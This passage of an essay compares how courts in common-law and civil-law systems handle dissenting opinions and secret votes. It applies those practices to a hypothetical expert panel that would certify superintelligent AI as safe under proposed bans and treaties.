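# Judicial dissenting opinions as a model for expert disagreement in AI safety rulings

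## The proposed certification and the ways courts record disagreement

A dissenting opinion is a judge's written explanation for voting against their own court's decision. Justices of the United States Supreme Court routinely publish dissents, while French judges are not allowed to. Lawyers have long disagreed about which practice produces better rulings and more trusted courts. This debate is now relevant to artificial intelligence because some people want to ban the development of superintelligence (AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) until scientists agree that it can be safe. A few scientists would probably still object even if the rest agreed, so whoever designs the procedure has to decide what to do with their objections.

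### The Statement on Superintelligence

The shortest version of the idea is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, issued in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its signatories call for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, and the early signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI scientists. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also reports that in a US poll that the institute itself released, 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable.

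The Statement names no body, vote or procedure for determining whether the consensus exists. A survey of AI researchers, a literature review by a scientific academy and a ruling by an appointed panel could each be treated as a measure of "broad scientific consensus", and they could easily give different answers in the same year. The word "broad" seems to mean that a few holdouts would not keep the ban in place. So the first condition already assumes there will be dissenters, but it gives them no role.

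The phrase "will be done safely" also covers more than the technical question of whether engineers *can* build a controllable system. Whether a particular company or government *will* build one depends too on its competence, its honesty and how much of a hurry it is in, so a scientist could accept the method and still distrust the organization using it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and signatory, told the institute that the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On that reading, it resembles the rules for new medicines or nuclear reactors, under which somebody has to judge what counts as adequate. A legal ban also has to end on some date through an official act, so a gradual shift of opinion among researchers would not be enough to end it.

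Suppose a law gave appointed experts, the *certifying panel*, the job of deciding whether a superintelligent system can be built safely and controllably. Their formal ruling that it can would be a *certification*, and a ground for lifting the ban. No body with the power to issue such a ruling exists.

### Two more detailed proposals

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly fewer than many near-frontier models used in 2025. Runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese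 inspectors, and either side could refuse. In a 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues present the agreement as an example of what the Statement's prohibition "could look like in practice", and expect that the halt could last for decades.

Their account of how the halt would end comes in two parts that don't quite meet. In the main text, Scher and colleagues suggest some possible conditions for lifting the restrictions:

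- a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that has solved such problems successfully for years
- "an established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a cautious development project under global monitoring.

They add that the details are still open to debate, and that world leaders might also want answers to unemployment or the concentration of power first.

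The treaty articles on duration and amendment contain none of these conditions. The agreement runs for an unlimited time, and amendments take effect by consensus of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Other countries may recommend amendments, which the Council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. A separate Technical Body, led by a Director-General the Council appoints, can propose changes to the computing thresholds, but any Council member can veto them.

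The proposal therefore uses "consensus" for both agreement among scientists, which the drafters hope for, and agreement among governments, which the treaty requires. The United States and China could agree to end the halt over the objections of most alignment researchers, and either country could keep it in place even if every researcher were satisfied.

Scher and colleagues make a serious argument that the consensus rule protects against short-term pressure to relax the limits. Under such a rule, a government that disagrees doesn't need to write a dissent because it can block the decision, a power its scientific advisers lack. The rule would also have drawbacks for a panel of experts. When one refusal can stop a decision, the pressure falls on whoever is refusing, and outsiders may never learn the reason for the refusal.

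The second proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. The ban would be permanent, so in principle there is nothing to certify, though a later Congress could repeal it. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the published bill text covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. "Most domains" is a lower bar than the Statement's "essentially all cognitive tasks", so the bill could prohibit a system that the Statement's signatories would not yet call superintelligent.

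The bill would also pause work on less capable but still advanced systems, those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

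*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describes an advisory board of AI experts that would give the department "independent scientific and technical advice". The summary contains no rule on how the board would vote or what it would do with a minority view. These gaps may have no practical effect for a while, since Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

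A permanent ban would still produce expert disagreement. Board members could well argue over whether a particular system has become superintelligent, though not over whether superintelligence is safe enough to allow. Their answer would determine whether the system needs approval or the department must see it destroyed. If seven of nine advisers judged that a system was not superintelligent and two judged that it was, the department would want to know the two advisers' reasons, and arguably so would everyone else.

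### The vocabulary of a divided court

Courts have handled divided panels for centuries, and an invented case is enough to introduce their terms.

A dam bursts and floods a farm. The farmer sues the dam's owner, who had inspected it exactly as often as the regulations required. Five judges hear the final appeal. Three hold that an owner who keeps to the inspection schedule owes nothing. Their votes decide the case, so their reasons form the *majority opinion*. A fourth judge also rules for the owner, but only because the farmer sued after the legal deadline, and explains this in a *concurring opinion*. The fifth would have made the owner pay. She writes a *dissenting opinion*, or *dissent*, arguing that the schedule was a minimum and that the owner had seen a crack and done nothing about it.

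Raffaelli (2012), in *Dissenting opinions in the Supreme Courts of the Member States*, a study for the European Parliament, draws the same line between the two kinds of individual opinion and groups both under the name *separate opinions*. (The International Court of Justice uses that name more narrowly, for concurrences.)

The owner has won by four votes to one, and the ruling is now a *precedent*, which means that later courts must follow it or at least take it into account. When the next dam fails, a lower court has to apply the majority's rule about inspections. The new claimant's lawyer can quote the dissent, but the judge can't base the decision on it.

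Twenty years later, after several more dams have burst despite perfect inspection records, the same high court takes another such case. A new majority holds that owners must act on cracks they know about. This *overrules* the old precedent, which stops being law. The new ruling is binding. It may borrow the dissenter's argument, perhaps even her sentences, but the old dissent still has no force of its own. Courts don't normally reopen closed cases when they change the law, so the change helps people with later cases, while the first farmer normally stays unpaid.

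Concurrences can matter as much as dissents. If two judges relied on the inspection schedule and two on the missed deadline, the owner would still win four to one. But no single reason would have the support of three judges, so the next dam owner could not tell whether regular inspections are a defence.

A certifying panel could split in the same way. Two of its five members might trust a mathematical argument about the system's goals but think the containment around it is useless. Two others might trust the containment but reject the argument, and the fifth might trust neither. The panel would then vote four to one that the system is safe, even though three of its five members reject each reason for thinking so. Anyone who saw only the vote would take it for a strong endorsement.

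### Secret deliberations and secret votes

Judges nearly always deliberate in secret. Raffaelli notes that many legal systems keep this secrecy without prohibiting separate opinions, including dissents, although people often treat the secrecy and the prohibition as the same thing.

*Secrecy of deliberations* covers what judges say to one another in private, such as their first impressions or an offer to join an opinion if a colleague drops a paragraph. *Secrecy of votes* is a stricter rule, under which nobody outside the court ever learns how each judge voted. The dissenter in the dam case could publish her whole argument about the crack without revealing that one of the majority had wavered until the last week. This would preserve the secrecy of deliberations but break the secrecy of votes, because her dissent would show how she voted.

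US Supreme Court justices confer in secret, then publish signed opinions that show each justice's position. By contrast, Raffaelli describes systems in which each judge's vote and opinion are also secret, and breaching that secrecy is a crime. The reasons civil-law countries give for such rules need a separate, fuller treatment.

Members of a certifying panel would have good reasons to meet in private, since they might discuss a company's trade secrets or the details of a dangerous capability. Those reasons support closing the meetings and removing sensitive passages from what the panel publishes. But if two members voted no, those reasons don't show that the panel should hide that fact or the members' general reasons for their votes.

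### A scale of disclosure

Several practices fall between full openness and full secrecy. The table orders them from most to least open, using the original dam case with its single dissenter as the example.

| Practice | What the public learns |
|---|---|
| Seriatim opinions | Five full judgments, one from each judge in turn, with no opinion of the court |
| Signed dissents | The majority's reasons, the dissenter's reasons and her name |
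| Anonymous dissents | The reasons on both sides, but not who dissented |
| Published vote count | The majority's reasons, and that the vote was four to one |
| Sealed record | The court's ruling now; the dissent later, or only for authorised readers |
| Nothing | The court's ruling, as if all five judges had agreed |

Seriatim opinions disclose the most but can be the hardest to use. If five judges each write a judgment, readers have to compare all five to work out which reasons a majority supports. In 2012, Raffaelli counted the UK Supreme Court among the courts that still followed this practice.

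Courts that disclose less about disagreement may withhold dissenters' names or their reasons, which serve different purposes. Reasons let later readers check the ruling against what has happened since. Names let the public hold members to account, but also let a government or an employer punish them. Anonymous dissents are meant to preserve the reasons without exposing their authors to punishment. This probably works less well on a small panel of specialists, where colleagues could often recognise an author from the argument alone.

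Publishing only the vote count protects members better, but an engineer can't learn from it what might go wrong. Even a count can reveal individual votes, because "five to nothing" shows how every member voted.

The sealed record differs from the other practices mainly in timing. The dissenter writes everything down, and historians or a later panel may learn a great deal from it, but the people deciding whether to act on the ruling don't see it in time. Someone also has to decide whether to unseal it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a comparable arrangement for test results on AI models, under which the Director-General may release detailed information to the public after judging that this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. If a certifying panel handled its dissents the same way, a member who thought the panel had made a fatal mistake would need to persuade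 an official, who might well agree with the majority, to make the dissent public.

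## The case for signed, published dissents in common-law courts

English judges gave individual judgments for centuries before anyone felt a need to defend the practice. L'Heureux-Dubé (2000), then a justice of the Supreme Court of Canada, traces it in *The Dissenting Opinion* to the fourteenth century, when judges hearing appeals in the common-law courts were already giving their opinions one by one (seriatim). She infers that judges and the public accepted the majority's vote as final, so open disagreement did not undermine the result.

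There were exceptions even in England. The Privy Council, the last court of appeal for British colonies, nearly always gave one unanimous opinion, because it was formally advising the monarch and thought it shouldn't give contradictory advice. In the eighteenth century, Lord Mansfield had the judges of the King's Bench settle their differences in private and deliver a single opinion. The House of Lords allowed dissents, but its judges mostly kept them for important cases. In her lecture *Judicial Courage and the Decorum of Dissent*, Kiefel (2017), then Chief Justice of Australia, says that Lord Radcliffe, who joined the House of Lords in 1949, remembered a dissent as "a serious thing".

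The US Supreme Court began with seriatim opinions too. After becoming chief justice in 1801, John Marshall replaced them wherever he could with a single "opinion of the court", which he often wrote himself. Thomas Jefferson, Marshall's political opponent, wanted the old practice back and urged Justice William Johnson, whom he had appointed in 1804, to fight for it. One historian whom L'Heureux-Dubé cites suspects that Jefferson mainly wanted to weaken Marshall. Johnson wrote to Jefferson in 1822 that after he first differed from the others in public, he was lectured on the indecency of it for the rest of the session. He gave way for a while, but later dissented often enough that his biographer called him the first dissenter.

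Marshall's reform made the modern dissent possible because an opinion of the court gives a judge who rejects it something definite to write against. When five judges each give a judgment, the dissenting one is just another in the series.

Dissents stayed fairly rare on the United States Supreme Court for more than a century. Under William Howard Taft, chief justice from 1921 to 1930, 84% of the court's opinions were unanimous. That changed in 1941, when Harlan Fiske Stone became chief justice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes much of the change to Stone, who didn't press his colleagues to keep their disagreements private. Others point to President Roosevelt's new appointees, or to a 1925 law that let the justices choose most of their cases and so turn away the easy ones. The law can't be the whole explanation, since the change came sixteen years later.

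Published dissents have remained common. *How the Dissent Becomes the Majority* (Baird and Jacobi, 2009) reports that they accompanied 54% of cases between 1953 and 1985 and two-thirds of cases between 1953 and 2000. These figures come from two sources that probably count differently, because otherwise nearly every case after 1985 would have needed a dissent. On either count, most cases had one. In the 2019–20 term, the court decided 62 cases and its members wrote 39 dissents and 42 concurrences, according to *Legal Clutter*, a law review article critical of the concurrences.

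Canada reduced dissents without banning them. Its Supreme Court started with seriatim opinions in 1877, and lawyers complained that they were repetitive and hard to reconcile. Members of Parliament debated the problem late in the century and left it to the judges. In the 1920s one chief justice encouraged his colleagues to draft a single majority opinion where they could, and in the 1960s another introduced a meeting of the judges after every hearing. Dissents fell from 41% in 1949 to 20% in 1990. But in constitutional appeals about fundamental rights, by L'Heureux-Dubé's approximate count, judges dissented in 78% of cases between 1982 and early 2000. It looks as though the judges gave up the dissents they cared less about.

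British judges have moved back and forth between single and separate judgments. Kiefel's earlier lecture, *The individual judge* (2014), reports Alan Paterson's finding that single judgments made up 68% of the House of Lords' output by 1985, fell back in the 1990s, and stood at 55% in the new UK Supreme Court by mid-2013. Raffaelli's description of that court as seriatim was therefore already out of date for about half of its work.

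### How a dissent is made

A few days after hearing a case, the nine justices of the US Supreme Court meet alone. The chief justice speaks first and the others follow in order of seniority, each giving a view and a provisional vote. If the chief justice is in the majority, he chooses which of its members will write the opinion of the court; otherwise, the most senior justice in the majority chooses. The dissenters decide among themselves who will write the main dissent, and any of them can write another.

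The judge writing the majority opinion then sends a draft to all the other judges. A colleague may join it, ask for changes as a condition of joining, or wait to read the dissent first. When the vote is five to four, the writer needs all four of the other majority votes, so each of those judges has some power over the wording.

The dissenter also circulates a draft to all the justices. The majority's author can answer it in a new draft or remove the passage it attacks, and the dissenter may then have to rewrite. This can go on for months. All votes remain provisional until the court announces its decision, and occasionally a draft dissent persuades enough justices to become the opinion of the court. The court publishes the signed opinions together, and a dissenter who feels strongly may also read a summary aloud from the bench.

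Kiefel explains that the judges of the High Court of Australia usually meet after the hearing to decide who will write the first draft, with the next sittings often only two weeks away. A judge who agrees with the draft but wants to add something can offer the author a paragraph. The author must add the name of any judge who agrees, so outsiders don't know who wrote the joint judgment, and commentators who guess are often wrong. This arrangement depends on every judge finishing. Kiefel recalls two cases in which all the judges but one had agreed on a draft, and the last judgment took so many months that the parties gave up and settled.

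Judges who defend published dissents argue that publishing them protects the judge's integrity, produces better reasons, helps later courts correct mistakes, and is honest to the public. Critics from the same legal tradition have an answer to each argument.

### Conscience and egotism

*Dissent and the Importance of Judicial Diversity* (Kirby, 2005) states the first claim most plainly. Michael Kirby, then a judge of the High Court of Australia, spoke of a "right and duty to dissent". He argued that a judge answers only to conscience and an honest understanding of the law and facts, and that judicial independence includes independence from the other judges. For Kirby, whether or not history proves dissenters right, they are vindicated at the moment of decision by having spoken the truth as they see it, so his argument would hold even if nobody ever read the dissent.

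US Supreme Court Justice William Brennan took a slightly narrower view. His *In Defense of Dissents* (1986) argues that judges have a duty to explain themselves when their disagreement is significant and deeply held, and that dissent for its own sake has no value.

In a 1921 letter that Baird and Jacobi quote, Taft called dissents "a form of egotism" that did no good and weakened the court's prestige. The court's view mattered much more to him than any one member's.

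Kirby's own record partly answers the charge that ego drives dissent. In 2004 he dissented in 38% of his cases, and in 52% of the constitutional ones, which he gives as the highest figure in the High Court's history. But in 1995, his last year on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, he dissented in only 36 of 234 decisions by his own count. If ego were driving him, it's hard to see why it would have been so much weaker nine years earlier. Kirby thinks a judge's reputation as a great dissenter depends on who the judge's colleagues are. The two courts also hear different kinds of cases, though, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to colleagues.

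Taft's suspicion has some basis. Antonin Scalia, one of the most famous dissenters of recent decades, wrote in a 1994 essay that it is enjoyable to write an opinion without having to accommodate anyone else. Kiefel observes, less warmly, that a dissenter has more liberty and needs to take less care. She still accepts that a judge who disagrees has a duty to say so, and asks only that the judge be brief.

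She is also sceptical of people who call dissenters brave. Lord Radcliffe found the language of heroism "comically inappropriate", and the former Australian chief justice Murray Gleeson observed that judges' working environment is "uniquely secure". That is probably fair to judges with protected tenure, but it also means that the judges who argue from conscience risk very little by following it. Experts who expect to return to a university or a company after serving on a panel might risk more.

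### Better reasons, and too many of them

Brennan also argued that a dissent keeps "the majority accountable for the rationale and consequences of its decision". Much of this accountability comes before publication, when the majority author can still repair or remove a weak argument that a draft dissent criticizes. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who served on the US Supreme Court from 1993 to 2020, thought nothing did more than a strong draft dissent to make a majority author refine and clarify an opinion. She credited Scalia with improving one of her own opinions this way, and Scalia made the same point from the dissenter's perspective.

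A dissenter may also help just by being willing to disagree. Kirby draws on Sunstein's account of group conformity, in which judges drift towards the majority because agreeing is pleasant and saves work. A single dissenter gives the others a reason to reconsider. This evidence is mostly judges' testimony about their own courts, and they may well remember the dissents that helped better than those that wasted time.

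The argument also doesn't explain why a dissent should be published after the dissenter has lost, if the benefit comes from the private draft. Baird and Jacobi discuss one answer, that colleagues would stop taking a threatened dissent seriously if it never appeared, but they aren't convinced. The threat works only if publication harms the court, and that harm would presumably fall on the dissenter too, so the theory doesn't explain why dissents are so common. A court could in principle require written dissents during deliberation and leave them unpublished, but judges might not put as much effort into them.

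Kiefel objects mainly to the number of opinions. Clients pay lawyers to read every set of reasons, and lower courts have to work out whether small differences in wording are differences in the law. She thinks judges are more likely to reach the right answer by discussing their ideas and having them challenged than by writing alone and growing attached to their drafts. A judge who always writes separately also tends to produce drafts too late to influence anyone.

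Kiefel's former High Court colleague Dyson Heydon took almost the opposite position. According to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *The idea of the professional judge*, he regarded joint judgments, and even conferences about cases, as a threat to judicial independence. Kiefel replies that agreeing with a colleague is also an independent act. She concedes that Sir Owen Dixon, a revered Australian chief justice, reportedly said he had never joined another judge's opinion without later finding reason to regret it.

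Most of this criticism is about concurrences. Penrose's *Goodbye to Concurring Opinions* proposes ending them but keeping dissents. That would have removed more than half of the separate opinions in the 2019–20 term and made rulings easier to read. But it would also hide a split like the one behind the four-to-one safety vote imagined earlier, where a concurrence would be the more useful warning.

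Kiefel does object to mocking dissents. Her example is *Liversidge v Anderson*, which the House of Lords decided in late 1941. A wartime regulation allowed the Home Secretary to detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" had hostile origins or associations. The majority held that a good-faith belief was enough. Lord Atkin, the only dissenter, said there had to be actual grounds that a court could examine, and compared the majority's use of words to Humpty Dumpty's. Lord Simon, the Lord Chancellor, hadn't sat on the case but heard about the joke and twice asked Atkin to remove it. Atkin refused, and for a long time afterwards the other judges wouldn't speak to him or have lunch with him.

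Atkin's view of the law later prevailed, and many lawyers treasure the opinion. Kiefel nevertheless thinks Simon was right to try, because ridicule lowers the standing of the court. She compares Atkin with Sir Ninian Stephen, an Australian judge whose courteous 1973 dissent also prevailed later. Rudeness therefore isn't necessary, though Kiefel allows that it may sometimes help if the author fears later judges will overlook the dissent.

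### Later correction and settled law

The most quoted defence of dissents is by Charles Evans Hughes, a former US Supreme Court justice who returned as chief justice in 1930. In a 1928 book, he described a dissent in a final court as an appeal to "the brooding spirit of the law" and to "the intelligence of a future day", when a later decision might correct what the dissenter sees as the court's error. No higher court can correct it, so the dissenter has to address future judges.

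L'Heureux-Dubé discusses several dissents that became law in Canada and the United States, but she writes that most never do and that the majority opinion usually shapes the law. She calls it speculative to ask whether the law would be substantially different today if the famous dissenters had kept quiet. The more modest benefit of a published dissent is that its argument is already in the court's own reports, where a lawyer can find it and a later judge can adopt it without seeming to have invented it.

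Baird and Jacobi suggest that some dissenters want results sooner. By arguing that the case depended on a different issue, these dissenters show future litigants how to bring a similar case that might split the old majority. They see such a dissent as partly a message to lawyers, who can act on it within a few years.

A remark by Louis Brandeis, who sat on the court from 1916 to 1939, counts against publishing dissents. He said that in most matters a settled rule is more important than the right one. People rely on the law when they sign contracts and build houses, and they can plan around a mediocre rule if it doesn't change. Taft gave a similar reason for suppressing his own disagreements. But Brandeis made the remark in a dissent, where he went on to say that the court should be readier to overrule itself in constitutional cases, because a legislature can't easily repair the court's mistakes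 there. He too sometimes kept a dissent in his files, which suggests that he weighed case by case whether publishing was worthwhile.

A published dissent also unsettles the law less than it might seem to, because it doesn't bind lower courts. People can learn from it that the rule may not last, which someone deciding whether to rely on the rule would presumably want to know.

Brandeis's argument works best where almost any rule will do, as with the side of the road people drive on. It is much weaker when the ruling is about a fact. If a panel wrongly concludes that a superintelligent system is controllable, settling the question makes nobody safer. L'Heureux-Dubé's defence also transfers imperfectly. It assumes, among other things, that the law often allows several answers to the same question, so a dissent can offer a different rule without implying that the court has failed. An expert who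 dissents on safety is more likely to be making a prediction that will turn out true or false.

### Honesty to the public and Sherry's proposal

Kirby calls the demand for unanimity among judges "infantile". He says judges who hide their disagreements deny the people the right to evaluate and criticise judicial choices. He adds that the pretence fools relatively few informed people. Governments know that judges differ, which is why they appoint them so carefully. In 2004 he dissented on, among other questions, whether officials could indefinitely detain a stateless person they could not deport. Kirby thought that informed people could disagree about such questions, and that Parliament and the public could judge the direction of the law only if they saw the disagreement.

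Scalia went further and argued that dissents raise a court's prestige. In his view, they show that the judges have thought about the other side, and when a decision turns out to be a terrible mistake, it is some comfort that at least one judge recognized it. How the public actually reacts is an empirical question, and a judge's intuition isn't much evidence about it.

Suzanna Sherry, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues in *Our Kardashian Court (and How to Fix It)* (2020) that the justices have become celebrities who play to their fans. She proposes a statute requiring the US Supreme Court to issue one unsigned opinion in each case, with no concurrences, dissents or vote count. This would go well beyond what Marshall did, since he left Johnson free to dissent. The public would still get the reasons for the ruling but would not know whether the vote was nine to nothing or five to four.

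The justices' celebrity is real. SCOTUSblog, a news site about the court, cites a 2016 study by Richard Hasen that found justices made eight times as many public appearances in 2005–2014 as in the 1970s. A supportive reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, reread Sherry's article after someone leaked the court's draft abortion ruling in 2022, and thought her plan more achievable than adding seats to the court. Lord Sumption, formerly of the UK Supreme Court, shares some of her impatience with separate opinions, though he didn't propose banning them. The High Court of Australia's *Examining the Judge* quotes his view that writing separately can satisfy the judge but is "not much of a service to the public".

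American justices were already dissenting in more than half of their cases between 1953 and 1985, mostly before the boom in their public appearances, so fame can't have started the practice. Sherry could fairly answer that separate opinions now add to the justices' fame, whatever the origin of the habit. Even so, justices who lost the right to dissent could still win fame through memoirs, lectures and television.

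Kirby's objection seems harder to meet. Under Sherry's plan, nobody outside the court could tell which justices were responsible for a bad ruling, or whether a new appointment had changed anything. A vote count could also leak, as a draft opinion did, and the public would then learn of the split from someone with a reason to reveal it, without the dissenter's argument.

Some defenders of dissent accept there is too much of it, but prefer restraint to a ban. Ginsburg thought judges should save dissents for important matters and first ask themselves "Is this dissent or concurrence really necessary?", a question repeated in the Federal Court of Australia's *I Dissent; But Why?*. Even Kirby thought it was sometimes highly desirable to aim for a single opinion. His old court in New South Wales tried to reduce needless dissents by assigning first drafts fairly and making sure the judges got on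 socially.

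## The case for a single voice in civil-law courts

Ginsburg asked American judges to think twice before dissenting but left the decision to them. In several European countries, the law forbids judges to publish dissents. Most of these are civil-law countries, where judges apply comprehensive written codes and earlier rulings have less formal weight than in England or the United States.

The former German constitutional judge Dieter Grimm, in *Some Remarks on the Use of Dissenting Opinions in Continental Europe*, traces the ban on dissenting opinions to the absolute monarchs. Judges ruled in the monarch's name, as his servants, so their personal views didn't matter. The idea that "the court adjudicates, not the judge" outlived the monarchs. From the late eighteenth century, the new legal codes added another reason for the ban. Lawyers believed that a complete code held one correct answer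 to every legal question, so they thought a judge who reached a different answer had made an error and saw no point in publishing it.

Grimm concedes that lawyers no longer generally accept this view of the law. It may suit a safety ruling better, since such a ruling concerns a fact. But the majority could still be wrong about that fact, and no legal code contains the answer.

### The French defence

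France's Constitutional Council decides whether laws comply with the constitution. The president of the Republic and the presidents of the two houses of parliament each appoint three of its members, and a third of these seats change hands every three years. Two former members, François Luchaire and Georges Vedel, defended the Council's secrecy, Luchaire in an essay published in 2000. Luchaire thought dissents would seriously damage the Council's authority, credibility and ability to reach decisions.

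Some of the Council's decisions pass by a narrow majority, or only because its president breaks a tie. If the losing side could publish a well-argued dissent, politicians would know how many Council members would have to be replaced before the law might change, and those replacements might come soon. Luchaire feared that politicians would then stop treating the Council's rulings as settled.

His argument about credibility is stronger. If votes were public, a member who voted as his appointer preferred would look like a party loyalist, and one who voted the other way would look to many politicians like a traitor. Even an honest member would face one accusation or the other. When votes are secret, there is no evidence for either. Government-appointed members of a certifying panel would face the same accusations if their votes were public.

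But secret votes also protect a member who does take orders. In June 2023, deputies in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, proposed a constitutional amendment to allow separate opinions at the Council. In their bill, they complain that the Council's members are mostly former politicians who got their seats for "services rendus" (services rendered). Luchaire and the bill's sponsors both start from the fact that politicians choose the members, but they reach opposite conclusions. Secrecy looks better if pressure on honest members is a greater danger than the appointment of compliant ones.

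Luchaire also thought that members who can't dissent have a reason to keep talking. The Council can uphold a law on condition that officials interpret it in a certain way. If a law let the police search any parked car, for example, the Council might uphold it only for cars that the police had grounds to suspect. Members who wanted to approve the law and members who wanted to strike it down could both accept that ruling. Luchaire expected that if members could dissent, everyone would be tempted to stick to his first opinion.

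A certifying panel could attach conditions too, perhaps certifying a system only if it stayed disconnected from the internet. In the car case, the compromise becomes the rule, and it works as long as the police follow it. But a compromise about a physical danger could satisfy every member of the panel and still be too weak to prevent harm.

Luchaire's most dramatic example is a deadly border dispute between two African states, which he heard as one of five judges at the International Court of Justice. Each state had chosen one of the five. Luchaire believed that the war would almost certainly have resumed if both of those judges had dissented in favour of the states that had chosen them. Instead, each wrote an opinion explaining how he had come to agree with the majority, and the fighting stopped.

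That court allows dissents, however, and the two judges chose not to publish one. They used their separate opinions to explain the result to the states that had chosen them, and the French rule would have barred those opinions too. The story is therefore a better argument for restraint than for a ban.

Raffaelli cites Luchaire and Vedel for two further worries. The first, which Sherry shares, is that judges will play to the public. The second is that outvoted judges might put their effort into their own dissents instead of helping to improve the court's text.

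### How far the secrecy goes

French judges still swear to keep their deliberations secret "religiously". According to Raffaelli, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, has held that a court can't describe its decision as unanimous, because that would reveal how each judge voted. The secrecy rule has been in force since the fourteenth century, except between 1793 and 1795.

The Constitutional Council disclosed less than France's other high courts. Troper (2010) observed that every member who took part signed its decisions, but outsiders didn't know how the members had voted, or whether they had voted at all. Its reasons ran to a few pages, while some foreign constitutional courts wrote hundreds. France's two other highest courts gave access to preparatory papers, including the opinions of independent legal officers. The Council published neither the report that a member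 prepared on each case nor that member's name. Two of the three members who left early in 2010 had written books, and Troper thought the secrecy explained the enormous curiosity such books could arouse.

Belgium enforces its ban on dissenting opinions through criminal law. Its Court of Cassation, the highest ordinary court, has held that a judge who publishes the judges' individual views on a case can be prosecuted. Belgium's Constitutional Court was originally created to settle conflicts between public authorities. According to Raffaelli, some scholars explain its ban by this origin, since a court meant to resolve disputes had good reason not to reveal its own disagreements. The ban remains, although the court has since gained much wider powers.

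Italy also makes it a crime to break the secrecy of deliberations. Since 1988, however, an outvoted judge has been able to ask for a record of the dissent and its grounds, which the court keeps in a sealed envelope. The change came with a law on judges' liability for damages, presumably so that a judge could later prove having opposed a harmful ruling. Some disagreement still becomes public. The Constitutional Court assigns each case to one judge, who normally also drafts the decision. When another judge drafts it, lawyers take this as a sign that the assigned judge disagreed with the result.

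Austrian judges can record a dissent in a private register that only their colleagues and, if there is an appeal, a higher court can read. Ordinary courts in Hungary keep dissents in sealed envelopes that a higher court can also open. Both arrangements let a court that can correct the ruling read the dissent, while the public still sees a united court. A certifying panel with no appeal body above it would not have that advantage, though sealing its dissents might still protect dissenters from blame, as in Italy.

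### The EU Court of Justice

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which is the final authority on EU law, adopted the secrecy that was customary in the six founding member states. Under its Statute, deliberations "shall be and shall remain secret". Josef Azizi, then a judge at the General Court (part of the same institution), explains in *Unveiling the EU Courts' Internal Decision-Making Process* (2011) that even the number of judges who supported a judgment is secret.

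Raffaelli points out that the Statute's secrecy rule covers only deliberations, and that judges in Estonia and Latvia can dissent even though their deliberations are secret. The EU judges could in principle start publishing separate opinions without new legislation, although an explicit rule would be clearer.

Azizi defends the present practice mainly because judges serve terms of only six years. Governments can reappoint them, and by tradition each judge's home state makes the nomination. The Swedish judge who joined the lower court after Sweden entered the EU had a first term of about seven months. In Azizi's view, secrecy compensates for this insecurity, because a government can't punish a judge for a vote it doesn't know about.

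Azizi extends the argument beyond reappointment to any judge who will need another job and so has a reason to care what future employers think. If a court published dissents, he would want its judges to be near retirement or to have come from the judiciary, even if their terms were as long as twelve years. The pressure to please future employers would be severe for members of a certifying panel, since the companies that want to build superintelligence are also some of the main employers of people who understand it.

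Supporters of dissent would rather change how judges are appointed than keep their votes secret. Raffaelli reports proposals for longer, non-renewable appointments and a smaller role for governments in making them. Such reforms would address the pressure on judges seeking reappointment, but a scientist who leaves an AI safety panel at 45 would still need another job.

Secrecy also affects how the EU judges write. One judge prepares a note on the case, and colleagues who disagree circulate notes of their own. If discussion doesn't resolve the disagreement, they vote, and the judges who lost continue to suggest improvements to the text. In 2001, the legal scholars Schermers and Waelbroeck argued that outvoting colleagues is more serious when those colleagues can't write a dissent, so the majority tries harder to accommodate them. They considered this especially valuable in a court that combines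 many legal traditions, because if the British and Irish judges had regularly dissented together, the court's judgments would have contained too little of the common law.

This can make the judgments hard to follow. David Edward, a former judge of the court who valued its way of working, admitted that some of them were "camels", after the joke that a camel is a horse designed by a committee. In rare cases, a national court has had to send the same case back because it couldn't understand the first answer. In *Comment on Katalin Kelemen*, a reply to Kelemen's study, the Danish scholar Hjalte Rasmussen wrote that lifting the ban would probably improve EU judgments. Luchaire and Brandeis both wanted courts to settle questions clearly, but a text written to satisfy every judge may not do so.

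The EU Court does publish one individual view, the Advocate General's. This member of the court doesn't vote on the case but gives a public, reasoned opinion on how the judges should decide it. According to one historical account, the founders created the post to make up for the lack of dissents. The opinion gives readers a second, signed set of arguments without putting any voting judge at risk.

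The Advocate General's opinion is an incomplete substitute for dissent. The Advocate General writes before the judges deliberate, and so can't criticize their reasoning. The judges reportedly follow the opinion in a high proportion of cases, and in those cases it offers no alternative to the judgment. Sometimes they reach the same result without adopting the opinion's reasons, and readers can't tell whether they rejected an argument or ignored it.

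A certifying panel could borrow the idea by having an independent scientist publish an assessment before the panel votes. If the panel then certified a system that the scientist considered unsafe, everyone would know the objection, but not whether any panel member shared it.

### Seven bans out of twenty-seven

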